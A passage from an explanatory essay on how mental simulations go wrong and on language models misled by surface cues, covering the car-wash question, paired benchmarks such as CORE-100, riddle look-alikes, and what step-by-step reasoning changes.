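| Copied from the quick answer | 95% | 95% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the person's belief should stay at 0.7 whatever the simulation's result. But it may rise, because the quick answer and the simulation agree and the person may treat them as two pieces of evidence. The people who answered the question about the glasses first and then tilted the glasses to match their answer were in this position.

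Repeating a good check has limits for the same reason. Two simulations with the first row's rates, and with unrelated errors, would raise belief from 0.7 to about 0.98 if both gave a yes. But suppose that 15% of false claims get a yes because the person has set up the scene wrongly, in a way that makes a false claim look just like a true one. More runs will remove the random errors but not these. However many times the person runs the same scene, a majority of yeses can't raise belief above

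0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3) ≈ 0.94

Two checks are independent in this sense if they go wrong in different cases, even if they use the same method. In Norton's example, someone who pictures only the view from the rod has no reason to doubt it. Picturing the view from the plate as well produces a contradiction, which shows that there is a mistake but not where it is.

The rates have to come from experience. A golfer can learn how often her imagined shots are right only by hitting real balls, and someone who has never compared their simulations with outcomes doesn't know whether their false-yes rate is 20% or 95%. A partial test that needs no outcomes is to change the scene so that the claim should clearly be false, and see whether the result changes. If the friend removes the car's wheels from the scene and the man still walks to the car wash, the car can't have been playing any part in the simulation.

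Simulation doesn't supply the starting probability either. Spaulding makes this point with an example in which John teases Mary. It is easy to imagine him doing this because he likes her and wants her attention, and just as easy to imagine him doing it to distract her and steal her wallet. Imagining each motive shows how well it would explain the teasing, but not how common it is. If the starting probability of theft is 1%, a yes from the simulation in the table's first row raises it only to about 4%.

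### How simulations go wrong

Simulations fail in four main ways, and a different remedy suits each.

| Failure | Example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong set-up | The rod and slot are parallel in both views | Writing down the assumptions, or starting from another viewpoint |
| Wrong dynamics | The golfer's imagined balls always land too far to the left | Comparing predictions with real outcomes |
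| Too few runs | One imagined tower happens to stand | Running the scene again with small changes |
| Omitted variable | The car stays at home, or nobody includes the blue ball | Asking what else the outcome depends on |

The third is the easiest to fix. If the model is sound but noisy, and gives the right answer in 70% of runs, the majority of three runs is right about 78% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs is almost always right. But if the model leaves something out and gives the wrong answer in 70% of runs, the majority of three runs is wrong about 78% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs is almost always wrong. The extra runs also agree with each other more and more closely, which can look like growing evidence.

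Being unable to imagine something is also weak evidence that it is impossible. *Thought Experiments* proposes that a thought experimenter works through a series of "what if" questions, and can conclude that a scenario is possible if they can build a consistent model of it and impossible if they can't. Concluding that it is possible is safe only if the model includes everything relevant, and concluding that it is impossible is safe only if the person has tried every way of building one. Someone who insisted on keeping the rod and slot parallel, for example, would wrongly decide that relativity is impossible.

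An omitted variable is the hardest failure to notice during a simulation, because the imagined scene can run smoothly without it. Clement's expert could fault his model of the spring only because he knew how real springs behave. Without such knowledge, examining the scene more closely doesn't help. Someone who doesn't know that water expands when it freezes can repeatedly imagine a full glass bottle in the freezer without ever imagining it cracking.

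## Language models on questions whose surface points to the wrong answer

A person who imagines walking to the car wash may never notice that they have left the car at home. In February 2026, social media users found that popular chatbots also overlooked the car.

Language models had made humanlike mistakes before. GPT-3, a model from 2020, often gave the tempting wrong answer to variants of the bat-and-ball puzzle. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that such errors had largely disappeared in ChatGPT, so it was surprising that much later models failed a question with no arithmetic.

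### The car-wash question

The original post asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four recommended walking. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich then put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that provides access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 chose "drive", the right answer. When he asked each model ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right.

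The models' reasons were often worse than their answers. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten repeats it gave the same argument but chose "walk" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through an automatic wash, but still chose "walk".

The polling company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% chose "drive". Some of the others may have pressed a button without reading, but the poll still undermines the popular claim that every human gets this right. Only seven of the 53 models did better than the people polled.

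Some defenders of the models called the question unclear, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. They have a point, because people rarely ask whether to walk unless walking would work, so a helpful listener might suppose the car is already at the car wash. A model could ask for clarification, but Chris Hay of IBM thinks constant requests would annoy users. The models' stated reasons are a bigger problem for this defence. Claude Opus 4.5 did suggest walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, as if the car were already there. But the models that chose "walk" in Wunderlich's test typically argued that the distance is short and that walking saves fuel.

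### Changing only the distance

One question can't reveal what produces the answer, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This let them read off the probability of each answer before the model wrote anything, and they scored each prompt as

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score favours walking. The test covered 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a car wash and a coffee shop. The right answer for the car wash is always "drive", while for the coffee shop it depends on the distance. If the need to bring the car determined the decision, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance.

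In most of the models, the car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop scores, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The car-wash scores were lower by a roughly constant amount.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
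| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

For a car wash 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B gives "walk" about 134 times the probability of "drive". It still favours walking at 1 kilometre, but favours driving at 2 kilometres. The need to have the car at the car wash is therefore only one factor in the model's answer, when it should rule out walking at any distance.

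GPT-OSS-120B favours driving to the car wash at every distance and would pass the viral test, but its scores still follow the coffee-shop pattern. It gets the answer right because it has only a weak preference for walking anywhere, so a modest shift is enough to make it favour driving. When the errand was to replace a flat tyre, the average shift was only −0.5, and at 10 metres the model slightly favoured walking. In Wunderlich's test, which asked for a reason as well as a choice, it was right once in ten tries.

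A shift can also be large enough to determine the answer. When Li and colleagues varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase, four of six models chose the workable option at every distance. In another test, where a cheap shop couldn't provide the service, five of six models answered correctly at every price.

### Why tricky questions need ordinary partners

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday choices, to find out how common such errors are. On the 142 basic prompts with a hidden constraint, 14 models averaged 84.2% accuracy. Accuracy was lowest, at 61.5%, on presence constraints, where something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. It was at least 81.7% on other kinds, such as a shop that is closed or a tool that can't do the job. On 19 scenarios that came in several versions, accuracy rose from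 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one.

The first version of the paper relied on HOB, and the current version explains why that wasn't enough. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it favours driving in all questions of this sort. Either way, the answer counts as correct. The two kinds of model give different answers only if the errand changes, for instance to buying a gift card at the car wash, which doesn't require the car.

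HOB includes such versions, but they differ from the originals by about ten words on average, so the answer could change because of the wording. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a paired test of 100 scenarios in which a tiny edit removes the constraint. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can easily carry. Five people rated each version, and a scenario stayed in only if at least four agreed on the best action both with and without the constraint.

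The main measure is selectivity,

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

where *p*A is how often a model chooses the action that respects the constraint when the constraint applies, and *p*R is how often it chooses that action when the constraint is absent. A model that always gets both versions right scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, although it gets every tricky question right.

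The average accuracy over the two versions is (1 + *S*)/2. Accuracy on the tricky version alone differs from this by

*p*A − (1 + *S*)/2 = ½ [*p*R − (1 − *p*A)]

The term in brackets is the rate at which a model over-applies constraints minus the rate at which it misses them. Testing only tricky questions therefore overstates a model's accuracy when the first rate is higher. GPT-5.4 answered about 92% of the tricky questions correctly but only 69% of the ordinary ones, so its average was about 80%.

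All ten models that Li and colleagues tested in July 2026 were flattered in this way. The table gives five rows of their results.

| | Constraint applies (*p*A) | Constraint absent (*p*R) | Selectivity (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

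Of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro did best and Llama 4 Scout did worst. The rate at which they applied the constraint when it was absent ranged from 12% to 39%. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it applied an absent constraint in 19 of the 100 scenarios and fell from first place to fourth when the ordinary versions were counted. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the human raters is well within the margin of error.

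Models also still made the car-wash type of error. When something had to be present for the task, as a car must be at a car wash, they chose the right action 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. But not every model made this type of error any longer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the presence questions right.

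Paired scoring also changes how well remedies appear to work. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for achieving the goal before answering. On HOB, the share of prompts it got right all ten times rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction barely changed its accuracy on tricky questions but raised over-application by about five percentage points. Of 12 planned comparisons between instructions and no instruction, only one showed a reliable gain in selectivity, and that gain was small.

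Another instruction had models search for a counterexample by imagining that the most salient resource or place was unavailable and checking whether the answer would still achieve the goal. This cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model began to answer nearly another third of the ordinary questions as if they contained the constraint.

Many benchmarks use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grader can make the same error. When Li and colleagues told the grader which constraint each scenario was about, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to questions from which they had removed the constraint. It graded all of them correctly when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

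### Riddles without the trick

Over-application is even clearer with riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made 30 such pairs, each with a real riddle and a look-alike without the trick, and gave them to nine models and 100 people.

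| | Real riddles | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models (average) | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the look-alikes. People made the opposite mistake and often took real riddles too literally. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% on the riddles to 34.6% on the look-alikes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. All nine models ran with their reasoning modes off and were asked to give an answer and a one-sentence explanation, so these results are about answers given with little written reasoning.

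To see how much memory affected the answers, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. The models with the best recall reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Each standard deviation of extra recall of a riddle was associated with 43% higher odds of solving it and 24% lower odds of getting its look-alike right.

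This is good evidence that a memorised answer can interfere, though it doesn't have to. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced equal shares of the riddles almost word for word, yet one handled the look-alikes and the other mostly didn't.

Some of the look-alikes are also oddly worded. "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining, and nothing about leaving on Monday does. This gives a model some reason to look for a trick, but people usually answered the same questions literally, so the wording doesn't force that reading. The exact size of the gap between people and models is less reliable, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle but couldn't do the same for the models.

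Tomer Ullman had earlier tried the same idea with pictures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Ullman tested models that accept images on a version in which one line really was longer. According to Fascendini and colleagues, the models still labeled the picture an optical illusion. They apparently associated the arrangement of lines and arrowheads with the word "illusion", and this association outweighed the actual lengths.

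### Other simple questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions in 20 categories. One question is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to have a boat repaired. Another is whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, and the older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Questions like the one about the boat formed one of the two hardest categories, with an average score of 40%.

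These figures suggest that the car wash was not an isolated failure, but they are rough. Each category has only five questions. The paper describes ten runs per question but reports 300 answers per model, which is three runs per question. It has no human results. It also has no matched questions whose obvious answer is correct, so the results can't distinguish a model that reasons correctly from one that favours the unexpected option.

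In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) tested models on variations of one easy problem. The problem says how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. Accuracy varied widely between versions with the same structure and difficulty, and many models scored close to zero. Reasoning models did better, but their accuracy still fluctuated.

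Control problems of a similar form ruled out difficulty reading the sentences or numbers as the cause. A solver that worked out who belonged to the family should do equally well on every version, so the swings in accuracy suggest that the models reached many of their right answers some other way. The models the researchers name, DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini, are now old.

### What the errors could mean

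These errors may have different causes in different tests. The models may lack the relevant knowledge, have it but fail to use it, or repeat a memorised answer. The questions may also be ambiguous.

Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the wrong answers to the car wash question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the automatic wash and still chose "walk". Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that this model never chose the correct answer, "drive", in 20 tries with the question alone. Adding facts such as where the car was parked raised the rate to 30%. Telling the model to describe the situation and the task before choosing an action raised it to 85%, even though this instruction supplied no facts about cars.

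The improvement was fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 tries with this instruction alone, but in only 0% to 30% of tries when the instruction was part of a long prompt from a commercial product. Neither study tested an errand that doesn't need the car, so some of the improvement could come from the instruction making models more likely to answer "drive" whatever the errand.

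*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case that models have the relevant knowledge. Its 1,145 prompts ask for help with impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models refused to go along with the task only 54.8% of the time, and more numbers made the models do worse. Sometimes a model pointed out the problem and then helped anyway. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked only about the underlying fact, the models got more than 90% right.

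That result is less impressive than it sounds, since the models had already mentioned the problem in those cases. We can infer little from it about the many prompts on which they never did. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge picking prompts that made a strong model fail, so the 54.8% doesn't estimate how often people will run into this problem in practice.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity, to detect whether the constraint applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, both open-weight models. The paper's title is probably too strong, because the prompts came from HOB, where the versions with and without the constraint often differ by several words, and the probe may have learned to detect the wording.

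The researchers also copied internal activity from a prompt that states the constraint into one that leaves it unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the score for the right answer by 6.4, on the same logarithmic scale as the distance tests, but had little effect when the constraint was absent. In GPT-OSS-20B, it changed almost nothing. So Qwen3-14B could use information about the constraint once the researchers had put it in the right place, but this doesn't show that the information was there beforehand. The copying may have failed in GPT-OSS-20B only because the researchers copied the wrong part.

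Questions that state the constraint provide more direct evidence, because the model doesn't need to know or infer it. Models still sometimes followed the surface cue on such questions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports results on 500 everyday questions of this kind, each with two options. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek-chat 36.4%.

Memorisation explains the riddle results better than it explains the answer "walk" to the car-wash question. That question went viral because it seemed new, so there was probably no stock answer to repeat. The answers also change smoothly with distance, which looks more like a general link between nearness and walking than recall of a particular text. Memorisation has since become a problem because it can produce the right answer. Marina Danilevsky of IBM says the viral example no longer works because models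 have learned it. A model that now answers "drive" may have learned about car washes or only about this question, and the gift-card errand is a quick way to find out which.

Ambiguity probably explains some of the answers to the original question and to the stranger riddles. It can't explain most of the errors on CORE-100, where at least four of five people had to agree on the answer to each version. If vague wording had caused those errors, people's choices should have been as scattered as the models'.

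The most plausible explanation for the everyday questions is that models often have the relevant knowledge but give it too little weight against a strong cue. That explanation also has to cover over-application, where a model acts on a constraint that isn't there. Both errors would make sense if "walk or drive" and "car wash" act as competing cues, and neither cue's effect depends on the model working out where the car is. But Li and colleagues measured only answers, and they say their results don't show how the models compute them.

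### Newer models

Most of the models in these tests date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested mostly newer models on easy questions in general. Of the 18 models, 16 came out after they finished collecting questions in July 2026.

The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. A question qualified only if at least one of several leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. At least three of four people also had to solve the first question in each group. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, while the people were right on 90.8% of the first questions. The best models now make fewer mistakes than individual people on these questions, which were chosen partly because earlier models got them wrong.

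The models are less dependable over repeated tries. Kelly and colleagues counted how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models averaged 85.8%. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, this would happen only about 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in particular questions, as they would if only a few were tricky for a given model.

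Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual questions, such as counting mugs without steam in a picture. Only four of the 136 groups test commonsense and physical reasoning, the category closest to the car wash question. The variants also aren't designed to add or remove a hidden constraint, so we can't tell from a high score whether the newer models have stopped applying constraints that aren't there.

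## What step-by-step reasoning changes in language models

The riddle study tested nine models with their reasoning modes off, and they often answered as if a question contained a trick when it didn't. A model that writes out its reasoning can reconsider a quick answer before giving it. Whether the answer improves depends largely on what the model writes.

### Text as working memory

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If it has to answer at once, it must follow the whole situation within that one computation. Writing out steps eases this limit, because everything the model has written becomes part of the input for the next piece.

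Suppose a coin is under the left of three cups. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right, then the left and right. A model that writes the coin's position after each swap produces "middle", "right" and "left", and it can work out each position from the previous one and a single swap.

The same arrangement also carries mistakes forward. If the model wrongly writes "left" after the first swap, the second swap leaves the coin on the left and the third moves it to the right, so the answer is wrong even though the last two updates are correct.

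Step-by-step reasoning helps language models count the letters in a word. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) gave six models five letter-counting questions, 100 times each. Accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning off and 99.3% with reasoning set to high. Most of the gain came on made-up words, whose letter counts the models couldn't have memorised.

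Reasoning steps help less when they leave out information that later steps need. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks of different sizes start stacked on one of three pegs. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* disks, so seven disks need at least 127.

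In a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a small model, Qwen3-4B, listed its moves but not where the disks were after each one. To choose a legal move, it had to work out the current positions from all its earlier moves. Its first 22 moves were correct, but on the 23rd it put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It kept making invalid moves, and at move 63 it wrote that all the disks had reached the target peg.

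### Sentences that describe unlikely events

A first step can also be wrong because it is based on the misleading reading of the question. If a model begins an answer about the car wash with "50 metres is a short walk", the next sentences may just add reasons to walk.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested whether reasoning helps models follow a sentence's grammar when its content is unlikely. In "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the mailman startles the dog and the dog barks, as one would expect. "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" has the same structure, but the mailman seats the waiter and the waiter delivers the mail. Someone who relies on what mailmen usually do will get the second sentence wrong.

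The researchers made such sentences harder by nesting more clauses inside them. At level 5, six nouns come before six verbs, and the reader has to match them in reverse order. The researchers used 360 sentences and 9,720 questions. The easy questions were about who did what. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at level 5.

| Model | Reasoning | Plausible | Implausible | Gap (points) |
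|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 62.6 | 32.5 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 87.5 | 71.7 | 15.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 83.9 | 51.0 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 99.5 | 93.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Off | 54.0 | 26.3 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | On | 93.9 | 72.0 | 21.9 |

Outside the medium questions, reasoning raised every score and narrowed every gap between plausible and implausible sentences, most of all for Claude. On the medium questions, which were about how many entities a sentence contained or what "the entity that was startled" did next, the gap widened. At level 5, reasoning raised Gemini's score from 39.9% to 79.4% on plausible sentences but only from 39.2% to 52.2% on implausible ones, so the gap grew from less than one point to 27. Claude's gap grew from 2 points to 18. These models solved many more problems with reasoning, but they improved most when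 the right answer was also the expected one.

Reasoning sometimes lowered scores on the simplest sentences. At level 1, Gemini's score on easy questions fell from 97.2% to 80.0% for plausible sentences and from 98.3% to 88.3% for implausible ones. Its scores on medium questions also fell. On hard questions, which asked about chains of causes, its scores rose from 45.0% to 72.5% for plausible sentences and from 40.9% to 56.7% for implausible ones.

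The reasoning models may have lost some marks because of how their answers were graded. One question asked how many distinct entities there are in "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case." The expected answer was three, but the reasoning models counted the case as a fourth, which seems defensible. Grading of this kind can't explain the drop on the easy questions, which didn't ask for a count.

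The written reasoning shows expectations overriding grammar. One sentence, read grammatically, means that a teacher read a mailman his rights. Gemini instead wrote that the police officer read the teacher her rights, which fits a police officer's usual role. It then looked for someone who had read the mailman his rights, found nobody and gave no answer. These later steps were reasonable given the misreading. Claude methodically matched the nouns with the verbs and answered correctly.

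A model's written steps are useful but not conclusive evidence, because they may not be what produced its answer. The same is true of people's explanations of their choices in Wason's card puzzle. The scores are better evidence, although the researchers ran the reasoning models only once per question and the other models ten times.

### Corrections and new mistakes

Reasoning can turn a wrong quick answer into a right one or a right one into a wrong one. Let *a* be the share of quick answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that reasoning corrects and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

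(1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*

Suppose reasoning corrects half of the wrong quick answers (*c* = 0.5) and spoils a tenth of the right ones (*d* = 0.1). If 30% of the quick answers are right, accuracy rises to 62%. If 97% are right, it falls to about 89%, because there are few wrong answers to correct. Reasoning breaks even when the accuracy of the quick answers, *a*, equals *c*/(*c* + *d*), or about 83%. A model can therefore reason equally well on two sets of questions but gain accuracy on one and lose it on the other.

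This may partly explain why the benefit depends on the subject. Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, had 15 models answer questions from three datasets, once quickly and once after reasoning. They treated the quick answer as a measure of knowledge and the change after reasoning as a measure of reasoning. Reasoning helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry but could do harm in fields that depend mainly on knowing facts. Larger models were better at both, but improved more in knowledge.

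The split between recalling an answer and computing one is only approximate, because a network can also compute while answering quickly. But it makes sense that reasoning helps little with simple facts. If a model doesn't know the capital of a country, reasoning for longer usually won't supply it, and may lead the model to abandon a correct guess.

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer either quick answers based on mental shortcuts or more careful ones. They collected 2,000 everyday questions, each with one answer of each kind. For example, the quick answer to a question about fasting diets is that they obviously work, because celebrities who follow them are in great shape. The careful answer includes questions about scientific evidence and long-term effects. The researchers made the two kinds of answer about equally long so that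 a model couldn't simply learn to write more.

They then tested the trained models on other questions. These are the percentages right for Llama-3-8B with one of the two training methods.

| Type of question | Before training | Trained on quick answers | Trained on careful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction problems | 82.5 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| Problems with a single equation | 90.7 | 77.2 | 94.4 |
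| School mathematics | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| Common sense, multiple choice | 71.4 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| Common sense, yes or no | 67.6 | 68.2 | 60.9 |

Careful answering did better on arithmetic and quick answering on common sense, though the common-sense advantage is weak. The quick style gained at most about 1.4 points over the untrained model. The careful style lost heavily on yes-or-no questions with one training method, but that loss almost disappeared with the other, which gave 67.4%.

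The careful models may also have learned partly a style of speaking. They used more words such as "might" and "possibly" and committed to an answer less often on common-sense questions, which is a handicap when the answer has to be yes or no. The study's two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, are small and now old, so the result is weak evidence about how much today's models should reason.

### Some cues get stronger

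Reasoning can also increase a cue's influence. In their main experiment, Halimeh and colleagues had 3,600 AI agents buy groceries in a simulated online shop, choosing between two products in each of six categories. In one condition, the shop preselected one product. In another, it labeled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product was preselected or labeled, so agents would choose it half the time if the cue had no influence.

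| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | 49% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| "Highest customer satisfaction" | 96% | 98% |

The averages don't show how much the models differed. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the nudge had practically no effect. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 99% of the time, up from 91%.

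Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects outside influence instead of removing it. The numbers fit that conclusion, but following the label isn't clearly an error. A shopper who knows little about two brands of pasta has some reason to pick the one that other customers liked. A preselected box is much weaker evidence of quality, so an agent that thinks longer is sensible to ignore the box and use the label. Relying on the label is still risky because a seller can write anything on it, and thinking longer doesn't reveal whether it is true.

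### What extra reasoning does for current models

The newest models score much higher but are similarly uneven. In Humanity's First Exam, the top five averaged only 85.8% on the strict measure, which requires a correct answer on every repeat and variant. Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks.

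Extra reasoning helped least with visual errors, which made up most of the wrong answers. This is probably because the written steps start from what the model has already perceived. If it has counted four mugs when there are five, doing the arithmetic correctly won't fix the miscount.

A little reasoning can provide most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on the strict measure with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort produced 78% of that gain. Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at low and very high effort, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored more than 18 points lower at low effort.

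Repeating the attempt has limits too. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

The exam measures reliability on easy tasks, and misleading associations are only one reason a model might fail them. The most relevant errors are the 8% of wrong answers in which the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise. Another language model assigned these causes, so the figure is approximate. All 18 models ran at the highest effort the researchers tested, so some of these errors still occur after a great deal of reasoning.

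### The "illusion of thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June, started a public argument about whether reasoning models reason at all. The researchers gave models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, and used simulators to check every move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed almost completely on large ones.

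Surprisingly, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of room for more. They also failed on the Tower of Hanoi at about the same size even when the question included a procedure for solving it and they only had to follow the steps.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the tests. The strongest objection concerns a puzzle about crossing a river in a boat that holds three. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people, yet the researchers counted every failure against the models. This was a mistake, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs. That version takes 11 moves to solve, and the model usually broke the rules after about four.

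Lawsen's second objection is that long solutions don't fit into the space allowed for an answer. But by his estimate a solution for 12 disks would fit, and most models failed before nine. He suggests that the models stopped early, and quotes one output that reads, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early explains incomplete lists but not illegal moves, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the original tests found many of those. *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) summarizes that replication as finding that flaws in the design explained some of the failures, but that the models still struggled with harder puzzles.

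The models must have become less accurate per move on larger puzzles, or changed how they approached them, because a constant rate of rare slips doesn't explain the remaining failures. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it gets all *m* moves right with probability *p*ᵐ. With *p* = 0.999, it would solve a five-disk puzzle (31 moves) 97% of the time and a ten-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) 36% of the time. Claude's accuracy was nearly perfect at five disks but close to zero at ten.

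Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials. This shows that they could state a general rule, or at least recall one, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. The computer running the program keeps track of the disks, so his result is compatible with the Apple group's finding that giving models the procedure didn't help. The models of early 2025 were much better at knowing a rule than at carrying it out for hundreds of steps.

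Those models are now far behind the best. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and rule-following tasks in Humanity's First Exam, even on the strict measure. The tasks are much shorter than a ten-disk puzzle, but this score leaves little support for the idea that language models inherently cannot follow a procedure.

### Is it Type 2 thinking?

Researchers often describe written reasoning as a move from System 1 to System 2, as *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) does. Evans and Stanovich's definition of System 2 requires working memory and the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from the real one, so slowness and visible steps alone don't meet it.

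Written reasoning meets the first requirement fairly well because the text holds intermediate results that later steps use. Removing the text hurts performance on exactly the tasks that need those results, such as counting letters in made-up words. The text can hold far more than human working memory and, unlike it, keeps old mistakes as reliably as correct results.

The sentences about mailmen and waiters are a good test of the second requirement, because the reader must accept an odd situation while answering a question. With reasoning on, Claude nearly managed this on the easy questions, but its beliefs about what usually happens still made a large difference on the medium ones.

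*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* argues that the drop in language models' written reasoning on very hard puzzles resembles the way people give up when a task overloads them. In experiments since the 1960s, people's pupils widened as a memory task got harder, then narrowed when it became too hard. The paper predicts that "rest" periods might restore a model's performance, as they do for people.

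The prediction is hard to believe, even though the curves look alike. A language model's weights don't change while it answers, so a pause has nothing to restore. A model could also have learned from human writing to give shorter answers to very long problems, since few people would list a thousand moves.

People also decide for themselves when to think harder, whereas Halimeh and colleagues point out that a model's training and settings largely determine how much it reasons. This difference is one of degree, because the models the Apple group tested wrote more as the puzzles grew, up to a point. "Type 2" is a reasonable label for what written reasoning does for a model's answers, but a poor guide to how the model produces them, since it predicts each word of careful reasoning the same way it predicts a quick answer.

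### Is it simulation?

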